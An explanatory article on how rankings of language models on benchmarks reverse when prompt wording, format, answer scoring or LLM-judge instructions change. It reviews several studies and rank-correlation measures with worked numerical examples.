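# Rank reversals between language models under different prompt distributions

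## What does it mean for a ranking of language models to reverse?

A rank reversal between two language models occurs when model A scores higher than model B under one way of setting a task and lower under another. A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a text in reply. Developers, buyers and governments compare models by giving each the same questions and counting the good answers. Many readers take a higher score to mean that one model is simply more capable than the other. A reversal casts doubt on that reading, because the questions stay the same and only their presentation changes. Philosophers have a similar problem with fragility, since it is hard to say which of two glasses is more fragile if each breaks under knocks that the other survives.

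### Items, conditions and scores

A benchmark is a standard test for language models, and each question or problem in it is an item. The tester usually inserts the item into a prompt template, a fixed wording and format with a gap for the item. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) define a template as a string with placeholders, and some of their templates differ by a single word. For example, in a request for a word without a certain letter, one template has "excludes" where another has "lacks".

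A tester can vary more than an item's wording. The same item can be given in English or Swahili, with four answer choices or none. A condition is one such way of presenting the task to a model. The conditions an evaluation uses make up its condition set, which is usually a tiny part of the prompt space, the set of all prompts that would count as presenting the task.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government institutes, tells evaluators to judge every model's output by the same criteria. But it says that whether to give every model the same prompts depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

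The simplest score is the proportion of items that a model gets right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two interpretations of this score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain. The same distinction applies to test conditions, such as prompt templates. A score over five templates measures performance on those five, and applying it to the whole prompt space requires assuming that they represent that space.

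### From many scores to one

A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score. If its compilers have tested the models under several conditions, they need a rule for turning several success rates into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum. Write p₁(M) for the success rate of model M under condition 1, p₂(M) for its success rate under condition 2, and so on, and give each condition a weight w that is zero or more. The overall score is then

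S(M) = w₁p₁(M) + w₂p₂(M) + … + wₙpₙ(M), where the weights sum to one.

The set of weights is called the weighting, or prompt distribution. It is called a distribution because the weights can be read as probabilities. If someone drew a condition at random with those probabilities, and then drew an item, S(M) would be the probability that M succeeds. Mizrahi and colleagues give every template a weight of 1/n when they average a model's performance over all the templates for a task.

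Real leaderboards use the same arithmetic. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. One of the nine, AutomationBench-AA, tests whether a model can complete office workflows across several business applications, and it counts for 5% of the total. In the professional indexes described in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the same test counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index and 5% of the legal index. The company bases the weights in these professional indexes on how often each kind of work comes up in the field.

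Those weights fall on different tests, so it isn't surprising if one model is better at legal work and another at running office software. A reversal is more surprising when the weights fall on different ways of presenting the same test, because the models are supposedly showing the same ability throughout. Artificial Analysis evaluates all models under identical conditions with consistent prompting. This is fair in that every model gets the same treatment, but it doesn't show whether the order would stay the same if the prompt changed for all of them.

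### Terse and detailed prompts

Take two invented models and a benchmark of factual questions. The tester uses two conditions. Terse prompts contain the bare question in a few words. Detailed prompts contain the same question with a paragraph of instructions on what a good answer looks like. Suppose that the success rates are known exactly, so that luck plays no part:

| | Terse prompts | Detailed prompts |
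|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% |
| Model B | 70% | 80% |

Let w be the weight on terse prompts and 1 − w the weight on detailed ones. In percentage points, A's overall score is 90w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 40w, and B's is 70w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 10w. A leads when 50 + 40w > 80 − 10w, which simplifies to w > 0.6.

| Weight on terse prompts | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 79 | B |
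| 0.5 | 70 | 75 | B |
| 0.6 | 74 | 74 | tie |
| 0.8 | 82 | 72 | A |

Models A and B stay the same throughout this table. Changing w from 0.5 to 0.8 reverses their ranking, even though the tester has learned nothing new about either model.

### What counts as a reversal

The gap in a condition is A's success rate minus B's. A rank reversal occurs between two conditions if the gap is positive in one and negative in the other. One occurs between two weightings if the difference in overall scores, S(A) − S(B), is positive under one weighting and negative under the other. A lead that shrinks to a tie is not a reversal.

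Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) express the definition as an inequality in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*. They multiply the gap in one condition by the gap in another, and there is a reversal if the product is at or below −δ for some positive number δ. A larger δ means a stronger reversal. In the terse/detailed example, the gaps are +20 and −30 points, so the product is −600. One such pair of conditions shows that neither model leads in every condition.

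One study compares LLM judges, which are language models that grade the work of other AI systems, using prompts in different languages. With English prompts, GPT-4o gave the same pieces of software an average score 35.63 points higher than GPT-5.4 did, and with Spanish prompts its average was 11.25 points lower. This illustrates a rank reversal, but because these are scores the models gave rather than received, it doesn't show which model is better at writing software, or even at judging it.

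Most changes in score do not reverse a ranking. In each case in the table below, A scores 90% and B scores 70% on terse prompts, and only their scores on detailed prompts vary.

| Change from terse to detailed | A | B | Gap, in points | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall equally | 90 → 70 | 70 → 50 | 20 → 20 | kept |
| The gap narrows | 90 → 75 | 70 → 70 | 20 → 5 | kept |
| The gap widens | 90 → 85 | 70 → 50 | 20 → 35 | kept |
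| Rank reversal | 90 → 50 | 70 → 80 | 20 → −30 | reversed |

When both models' scores fall equally on the detailed prompts, those prompts are harder for both models, and the difference between their scores stays the same. Mahmood and colleagues account for such shared changes by splitting each score into the model's general level, any shift that all models share in a given language, and an interaction specific to that model in that language.

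The same arithmetic works on the terse/detailed example. A averages 70 over the two conditions and B averages 75. The two models together average 80 on terse prompts and 72.5 overall, so terse prompts are 7.5 points easier than average. Adding 7.5 to A's average predicts a score of 77.5 on terse prompts. A actually scores 90, and the extra 12.5 points are the interaction. B scores 12.5 points below its own prediction. A's score minus B's on terse prompts is therefore the sum of −5 points from the difference in their averages and +25 from the interaction, while on detailed prompts the two parts are −5 and −25.

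An interaction does not always reverse a ranking. In the row where the gap narrows, the general levels differ by 12.5 points and the interaction moves the gap by only 7.5 points either way, too little to change its sign. The size of the score changes is also a poor guide to whether a ranking reverses, because two models can each lose 20 points and keep their order, while two nearly equal models can switch places after a change of a single point. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* that unstable scores may lower confidence in a conclusion, whereas a reversed ranking contradicts it.

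### Measuring agreement between whole rankings

A leaderboard with twenty models contains 190 pairs, and researchers usually summarise how well two such rankings agree with one number. The commonest is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of models and check whether the two rankings put its members in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1, for identical rankings, to −1, for exactly opposite ones. (Tied scores need a small correction.)

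We can add two weaker models to the example. C scores 60% on terse prompts and 45% on detailed ones, and D scores 40% and 30%. The order is A, B, C, D on terse prompts and B, A, C, D on detailed ones. Of the six pairs, only A and B reverse and the other five keep their order, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on rank positions instead of scores. Because it uses squared differences in position, one model moving five places lowers it much more than five models moving one place each. Here A and B each move one place, and rho is 0.8.

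Kendall's W extends the idea to any number of rankings. It uses the sum of each model's positions across all the rankings. These totals are most spread out when the rankings agree perfectly, and they bunch together when the rankings have nothing in common. W is the sum of the totals' squared deviations from their mean, divided by the largest value that sum could take. In the example, the totals are 3, 3, 6 and 8, with a mean of 5. Their squared deviations add up to 18, against 20 for two identical rankings, so W is 0.9. The same swapped pair gives 0.67, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the measure, which is a reason not to compare figures from different measures.

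Tau, rho and W also don't show whether the best model has changed. If C and D had traded places instead of A and B, all three would have the same values, although the top model would be unchanged. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) points out that standard rank correlations put equal emphasis on all positions and so cannot distinguish disagreements in different parts of a ranking. In longer lists, a swap at the top also has less effect on the coefficients. If the top two of ten models swap and nothing else moves, tau is 43/45, or about 0.96. With twenty models it is about 0.99.

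In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) ranked the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia by several measures of how central each page is to the network of links. Two of the measures agreed with a tau of 0.92, above the 0.9 threshold at which researchers often treat rankings as equivalent, yet their top twenty lists had no page in common. One list began with the United States, the United Kingdom and the Second World War, and the other with a rural district called Kharqan. Tau was high because the measures agreed almost exactly on 89% of the pages, which outweighed the implausible pages at the top of one list. Vigna also found the opposite problem, where rankings with nearly identical top pages had a mediocre tau because of noise among millions of obscure pages.

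Language model rankings are far shorter, but they show the same effect. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with an LLM judge and reworded the judge's instructions. On two of their five tasks, the top model changed in two of four comparisons on one and one of four on the other, even though the average tau was 0.80 and 0.83. In an older example, *PPLqa* (2024) compared rankings across different tests rather than different prompts, using the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of models, as it stood in September 2023. The average tau between tests was 0.43 among the top ten models and 0.33 among the top four, and it rose as more of the list was included.

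One remedy is to give more weight to pairs near the top. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of tau, taken from Vigna, in which first place has weight 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, and the weight of a pair is the sum of the weights of its members' places in both rankings. With four models, swapping the top two gives a coefficient of 0.52 and swapping the bottom two gives 0.81, whereas plain tau is 0.67 for both. This is an improvement, but someone has to choose how steeply the weights fall, and a single coefficient still does not identify the winner, so a reader who cares about first place has to check it directly.

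### Two reasonable weightings

Two buyers could have good reason to choose differently between A and B. One runs a help desk whose staff type hurried questions, so 80% of the prompts are terse. The other runs software that adds a page of instructions to nearly every question, so only 10% of its prompts are terse. The help desk should buy A, which beats B there by 82 to 72. The software firm should buy B, which wins by 79 to 54. Both choices are correct because each buyer weights the prompts to match its own use.

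If both buyers' weightings are reasonable, it is hard to say which model is more capable for a third person with no particular use in mind. Equal weights favour B by 75 to 70, but equal weighting is also a choice, and it matches neither buyer's prompts. More testing would not settle the question, because the example already gives all four success rates exactly.

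## How much do rankings change when only the wording or format of the prompt changes?

Models A and B are hypothetical, with success rates chosen to produce a reversal. Real models also swap ranks when only the wording or format of the prompt changes. The share of model pairs that swap ranges from about 1% in some tests to 25% or more in others. Much of this variation comes from how close the models' scores are, though the task and the kind of edit also matter.

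### Hundreds of wordings for one task

Most benchmarks use one prompt template per task. Mizrahi and colleagues tried hundreds of templates on 39 tasks from three benchmarks. LMENTRY has simple language exercises, such as writing a word without a given letter. BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite are selections from a much larger collection of tests. Earlier models scored below the average person on the "Hard" tasks.

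For LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the new templates, and a team member read them all and removed the 10% to 16% that did not fit the task. For BIG-bench Lite, the team used templates that people wrote after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them. In the main test, the team scored about 6.5 million answers from 16 publicly downloadable models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters. They also ran a smaller version on four OpenAI models.

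| Benchmark | Tasks | Templates per task | Kendall's W, lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | about 240 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | about 175 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 7 to 12 | 0.32 to 0.91 |

The first two benchmarks use so many templates that W nearly equals the average Spearman's rho between two templates' rankings. On the least stable LMENTRY task, the rankings from two randomly chosen templates therefore correlate at only about 0.27. On the most stable BIG-bench Hard task, they correlate at about 0.87, so one template's ranking predicts the others fairly well.

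On 15 of the 25 tasks in LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, at least one pair of templates had a negative tau, so most pairs of models changed order between the two templates. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one template and ninth with another. These are extreme cases, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked the pair of templates that agreed least, and 175 templates give more than 15,000 pairs to choose from. Each score is also based on only 100 questions. W is a better guide to what usually happens because it uses every template.

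### One word, opposite effects

The swap of "excludes" for "lacks" shows how a reversal comes about. Averaged over the templates that differ only in this word, the change cost Flan-T5-large 28 percentage points and gained Flan-T5-XL 46. The two models belong to the same family and differ mainly in size. With one particular template, the results were:

| Instruction | Flan-T5-large | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
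| Write a word that *excludes* the letter … | 54% | 19% |
| Write a word that *lacks* the letter … | 12% | 81% |

The smaller model leads by 35 points with "excludes" and trails by 69 with "lacks". Neither word makes the task harder in general, so almost all of the change comes from the interaction between model and wording. Swapping the words moved 12 of the 16 models by less than ten points on average. A ranking can therefore change a good deal because a word strongly affects one or two models, even when it makes little difference to the rest.

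Changing only the punctuation can also reverse a ranking. Mizrahi and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models which of two words rhymes with a third. With a comma before the options, text-davinci-003 scored 17% and text-davinci-002 scored 6%. With a dash, text-davinci-003 scored 60% and text-davinci-002 scored 73%. But a large change in scores doesn't always change the ranking. When the prompt asked for a "term" rather than a "word" that lacked a certain letter, three OpenAI models each scored 38 to 50 points lower but stayed in the same order.

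### Changing only the layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording fixed and varied only the layout. Their results are therefore harder to attribute to slight differences in meaning, such as the one that may exist between "excludes" and "lacks". The formats differed in features such as capitalization, the punctuation after "Passage", the spacing between fields, and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 53 classification tasks. With ten formats per task, the median difference between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest difference they found was 76 points.

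They also measured how often models change places. In cases where one model led by at least two points under one format, they counted how often the other model led by at least two points under a different format. This happened 14% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B against LLaMA-2-70B, even though the 70B model has more than five times as many parameters, and 14% of the time for LLaMA-2-7B against Falcon-7B. With 1,000 questions per test, both leads were statistically significant in 76% of the first pair's reversals and 47% of the second's, or about 11% and 7% of all cases.

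*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv et al., 2025) varied five things at once: the labels on the answer options, the marks between them, their order, the phrasing of the instruction, and whether the prompt included worked examples. This produced more than 6,500 versions of each question. The paper published 250 million answers to 7,800 questions from five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the prompt, one of these models, OLMo, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. Thousands of prompts will include some very bad ones, so this range is a poor guide to how much scores differ between two ordinary prompts.

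In DOVE, different formats suited different models. OLMo had its highest average score with Greek letters as option labels, while Mistral had its third highest. Habba and colleagues report that the models' ranking changes with such choices. Worked examples narrowed the range of scores, but it remained above 20 points on the datasets they plotted.

### Multiple-choice leaderboards

Leaderboards have often relied on multiple-choice tests, where the options can be rearranged without changing the question. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models from the phi-2, Yi, Mistral and Llama 2 families, mainly on MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Small changes to the options or to how the answer was read off moved models by up to eight places in the ranking. When the team shuffled the options in three subjects, Yi-6B fell from third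 to ninth, while Yi-34B and Llama-2-70B stayed first and second.

The correct answer was then put in the same position for every question on the exam. The table compares Llama-2-7B with its chat version.

| Position of every correct answer | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 31% |
| B | 30% | 69% |

A model that always answered "A" would get full marks in the first row without knowing anything, so the reversal reflects a tendency to choose certain letters much more than any difference in knowledge. Ordinary exams don't put every correct answer in the same place, but because of the same tendency, reordering the options can still shift scores by a smaller amount.

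Edits to the instruction changed the rankings much less. Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name from the prompt, and in another test ended it with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". The new rankings agreed with the originals, with a tau above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, or above 0.8 on the usual scale from -1 to 1.

Rankings of newer open models are still unstable. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups of a kind that evaluators use. Four models came first in at least one set-up, but two of them won 24 of the 26 between them, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two won once each, by one question and by three.

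In Parupudi's results, Mixtral 8x7B ranked eleventh in the standard set-up and first in another, though it never scored above 66%. Every other model must have scored 66% or less in that other set-up, including Gemma 4 31B, which scored 88% in the standard one. Drops this large are hard to explain by wording, and Parupudi attributes more of the instability to the scoring method than to the prompt's format or the order of the options.

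### Newer models

Better models are still sensitive to the wording and format of prompts, as were the models in the early studies, which are now long out of date. For the strongest commercial models, however, there is less evidence about changes in rankings than about changes in scores.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made changes that leave the correct answer the same, such as typos, extra spaces, paraphrases, and quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. They ranked six Llama 3 and Qwen3 models before and after each change. A single change altered the order in 63% of cases. That counts any swap, even between two models a fraction of a point apart, so the correlations are more informative:

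| Change to the prompt | Spearman's rho, no worked examples | Spearman's rho, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation, or split words | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Quotation marks or newlines around the prompt | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.73 |

With six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives a rho of 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.89. The first row is therefore roughly what one or two such swaps would produce. A rho of 0.66 results when one model falls three places, which is a large drop among six models.

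Romanou and colleagues also measured score losses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, though they left both out of the rankings. For each kind of change, they averaged the largest loss on each of six benchmarks. Typos and other word-level damage lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, similar to the losses of the open models. Padding the prompt with stray characters lowered each score by less than two points, compared with 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, by 5.7. Such uneven losses could reverse the order of two models that start within a few points of each other.

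Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, found that whether Claude Sonnet or GPT-4o did better on mathematical statements depended on how the statements were reworded. They reworded 103 theorems in up to eight ways and asked nine models whether the statements were true. When the rewording turned a comparison around, for example from "√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x", Claude got 16.7% wrong and GPT-4o got none. When it replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o got 10% wrong and Claude 6% to 8%. This second gap is at most about four statements, since each kind of rewording has at most 103. No model was best on all eight kinds.

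A "rewording" sometimes changes the question, which is a good reason for caution about reversals in general. The same authors found four incorrect paraphrases among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, an earlier mathematics benchmark. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. Faulty paraphrases probably do not explain the results of Mizrahi and colleagues, who checked theirs by hand and found that rankings by average score were almost the same with the faulty ones left in.

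*AlienBench* (2026) scores more recent commercial models under an original prompt and five rewordings written by hand. It measures how novel a model's output is, so a higher score does not mean a more correct answer. The table shows how four models rank under each wording.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Wording 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st | 1st | tied 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
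| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2nd | 2nd | tied 1st | tied 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | tied 1st | 4th | 1st |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4th | 4th | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 4th |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 Astra each come first, alone or tied, under at least two of the six wordings. Claude and Gemini are never more than 1.2 points apart, which is about as much as a typical change of wording moves a model's score. GPT-6 Luna is last under five of the six.

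### Crowded middles and stable ends

The same pattern appears in a larger example from the German public sector. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to help public bodies choose a model, and checks whether its rankings depend on the prompt. Fifteen models summarised 850 EU legal documents under three prompts: a generic one, the benchmark's own, and one that asked for a summary in four set sections. The open models listed have 1 to 70 billion parameters.

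Some models moved by up to ten places on BERTScore F1, a measure of how closely a summary resembles a reference text. On the overall score, which averages three measures, the largest move was seven places. But the scores changed little. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle had such similar scores that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places. The top and bottom groups stayed apart under all three prompts. Dalerci and colleagues conclude that readers should treat the ranking as a set of broad tiers. They tested only summarisation, which they chose because it gives models the most freedom in how to respond.

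*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) lets us compare benchmarks where models' scores are close together with benchmarks where they are spread out, using the same 23 models. The researchers reworded the questions themselves in three benchmarks, first by substituting synonyms and then by rearranging sentences. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average but barely changed the ranking, with a tau of 0.98. Some of the loss came from rewording that damaged the questions, such as changing Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" to a "ladder of necessities". The ranking was less stable on SQuAD, where models find an answer in a passage, and on AMEGA, a set of open-ended medical questions.

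Closely spaced scores explain at least part of this. Without the three weakest models, scores range from 57% to 86% on MMLU, but only from 84% to 94% on SQuAD when partly correct answers earn partial credit. The MMLU sample also has nearly 16,000 questions, compared with 1,000 for SQuAD and 135 for AMEGA, so chance is more likely to reorder the models on the smaller two.

If we ignore ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which puts several results on one scale.

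| Test | Models | Tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, reworded questions | 23 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 1% or less |
| SQuAD, reworded questions | 23 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 4% to 7% |
| AMEGA, reworded questions | 23 | 0.87 to 0.89 | 6% to 7% |
| German-language summaries, overall score | 15 | 0.68 | 16% |
| German-language summaries, BERTScore F1 | 15 | 0.51 | 25% |
| SQuAD v2, reworded instructions to an LLM judge | 4 | 0.18 | 41% |

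In the last row, from Subasic and colleagues' study of LLM judges, GPT-4o's answers ranked from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus's from first to fourth. The study covered only four models and 100 questions per task, so it is weak evidence about how often such reversals happen in general.

### Where reversals are common and where they are rare

Models are most clearly at risk of changing places when their scores are close. The evidence on model size is more mixed. Alzahrani and colleagues found the most disruption among small and medium-sized models, and in Brittlebench, padding hurt the smaller Llama and Qwen models most. But in tests by Kostić and colleagues, larger models lost less than small ones on SQuAD and AMEGA and more on MMLU, perhaps because the weakest models had so few correct answers to lose. Gemma 4 31B, which led in Parupudi's standard set-up, also had the widest range of scores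 of all 12 models. Small models seem to change places more often, but this may be partly because many of them have similar scores.

Reversals are also common when the reply must follow a rigid format. LMENTRY, whose tasks require a single word or a sentence ending in a set way, produced some of the lowest agreement between rankings in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues. In *PrExMe!*, Leiter and Eger (2024) had seven open models grade translations and summaries using 720 templates. Changing the requested scale from "0 to 100" to "-1 to +1" could strongly affect which models ranked as the best graders.

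Reversals are rare when the models' scores are far apart, the test has thousands of questions and the edit is an ordinary rewording. Worked examples in the prompt also make reversals less likely. But an unsuitable format can still reverse a wide lead. Gemma 4 31B scored 89% in its best set-up and 31% in its worst, on the same questions.

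## How much of the change comes from scoring and chance?

Gemma 4 31B presumably had the same knowledge in its worst set-up as in its best. Part of such a difference in scores can come from how the tester marks answers, and part from chance, because a test has a limited number of questions and a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Better marking makes rankings much steadier on some benchmarks, and many small reversals are no larger than chance would produce. Some reversals are too large for chance to explain, but few studies have checked both marking and chance.

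### Correct answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Where possible, they scored each model twice, once with the usual automatic rules and once with an LLM judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

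Testers usually score multiple-choice questions by log-likelihood. They compare the probabilities a language model assigns to the answer options, such as "A", "B", "C" and "D", and count the most probable one as the model's answer, without having it write a reply. This can fail when the prompt asks for a reply that doesn't start with one of the options. One of the 12 templates, for example, asks for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so all four letters are unlikely as the first word, and the most probable of them may not be the option the model would have gone on to choose.

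Testers often score written answers by rigid matching, which compares the words of the reply with those of a reference answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the reply "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". A template that happens to elicit numerals will then score higher than one that elicits spelled-out numbers, even though both answers are correct.

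The table shows how well the rankings from different templates agree, measured by the average Spearman's rho over all pairs of templates. Each row uses the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Models | Usual rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
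| NarrativeQA (stories) | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours gives a rho of 0.8, and moving one model two places gives 0.4. So on ARC-Challenge, most pairs of templates produce the same order when the judge marks the answers. On GPQA Diamond, the typical disagreement is still nearly as large as one model moving two places. MATH rankings are stable under both scoring methods because the automatic rule uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions.

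Hua and colleagues also report higher agreement for the judge, including 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but these figures cover all seven models, while log-likelihood scoring covered only the four open ones. Adding models with very different scores raises agreement under any scoring method. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the open models scored 83% to 90% with the judge, and the commercial ones scored 94% to 96%.

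Two figures in the paper's text conflict with its tables. The text gives the range of Gemma 2's judged accuracy on ARC-Challenge as 0.17 and the standard deviation as 0.005. Twelve scores that span 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the range is probably a misprint for 0.017. The text also gives the NarrativeQA correlation under the usual rules as 0.40, but the table gives it as 0.59. Neither discrepancy affects the main comparison, but the second makes the improvement on NarrativeQA look larger than it was.

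Scoring also affects older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, replacing the automatic rule with a judge cut the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. The automatic rule had missed many of the model's correct answers.

Still, some answers do change with the template. Three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 88% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond the figure was only 52%, so correctness depended on the template for nearly half the questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which fits SimpleQA much better than GPQA Diamond. On MATH the figure was 68%, yet the rankings hardly changed, presumably because gains on some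 questions offset losses on others.

Strict scoring is appropriate for some uses. If a company's software accepts only a single letter, it can't use a correct answer written as a full sentence. But a strict score is a poor measure of what a model knows about science.

### Judges have prompts too

An LLM judge is also a language model with a prompt, so using one may replace one kind of sensitivity with another. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, make this argument in reply to Hua and colleagues. They reworded the judge's instructions and left the texts it judged unchanged. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did the same with a widely used benchmark, and Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran judges without changing anything. These experiments are easy to confuse with ones that change the tested model's prompt.

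| Study | Tested models' prompt | Judge's prompt | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | varied | fixed | rankings of 4 to 7 models |
| Romanou and colleagues | varied | no judge | rankings of 6 models |
| Subasic and colleagues | fixed | varied | rankings of 4 models |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | fixed | varied | verdicts on single items |
| Yorke | fixed | varied | verdicts between 2 models |
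| Ayyagari | fixed | fixed | rankings of 10 models |

JudgeSense gives 25 judges each of its 880 items four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a rewording of it. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" might become "Is the following statement accurate?" The effect of rewording is the judge's rate of agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its rate of agreement across the two wordings. Subtracting keeps ordinary inconsistency from counting as sensitivity to wording.

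| Judge's task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues had set two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Only the first two tasks clearly show a larger loss once the analysis accounts for similarities between judges from the same company. None of the judges came from OpenAI. Much of the instability in coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale, which gives ratings many chances to shift by one point. When the researchers grouped the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points.

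These are changes in single verdicts, and a ranking can stay the same despite many of them. When Subasic and colleagues reworded their judge's instructions, the ranking of four models never changed on conversations from DailyDialog, where the instructions came from a benchmark called MT-Bench. On SQuAD v2, where the judge compared answers with a reference, 43% of rank positions changed and tau was only 0.18. Yet across the whole study, the judges' individual scores were less consistent under the MT-Bench instructions than under those for checking answers. The four models probably had similar scores on SQuAD v2, so small changes could reorder them. When the researchers reran judges with fixed prompts, individual scores agreed closely, but they don't report how much the rankings changed, so it is unclear how many of the position changes would have happened without rewording.

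The SQuAD v2 result is the biggest problem for Hua and colleagues' findings, because their judge also compared replies with a known answer. They replaced their judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge and found almost the same agreement between rankings (0.96 against 0.95), but they did not report rewording the judge's instructions. However, their judge had an easier task. It only had to decide whether a reply matched, usually on multiple-choice or short-answer questions, while the SQuAD v2 judge gave a score from 1 to 5 for completeness and accuracy.

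Repeated judging seems to make rankings more consistent. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) scores each candidate solution to a research-level mathematics problem with 64 calls to the judge and averages the results. Rankings of the solutions under two judge prompts correlated at about 0.96 for one judge and 0.95 for another. By contrast, in a very small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven, even with 20 trials per question.

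### Running the same test twice

Testers usually set a judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Its verdicts on the same input can still vary, though in principle they should be identical, because companies run many users' requests together on shared hardware. This can cause tiny rounding differences that change one word and then everything after it.

Yorke measured how much this matters on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 judged answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, which stayed the same throughout. In the table, an outcome is a win, a tie or a loss for GPT-4.1 mini, and a direct reversal is a change from win to loss or from loss to win. A score of 50 means the two models are level.

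| Change to the judge's instructions | Outcomes that changed | Direct reversals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 21.2% | 2.0% | 53.5 |
| Describe the task as coding help | 23.3% | 2.9% | 53.9 |
| Put accuracy first | 26.9% | 5.1% | 53.0 |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 4.0% | 49.4 |

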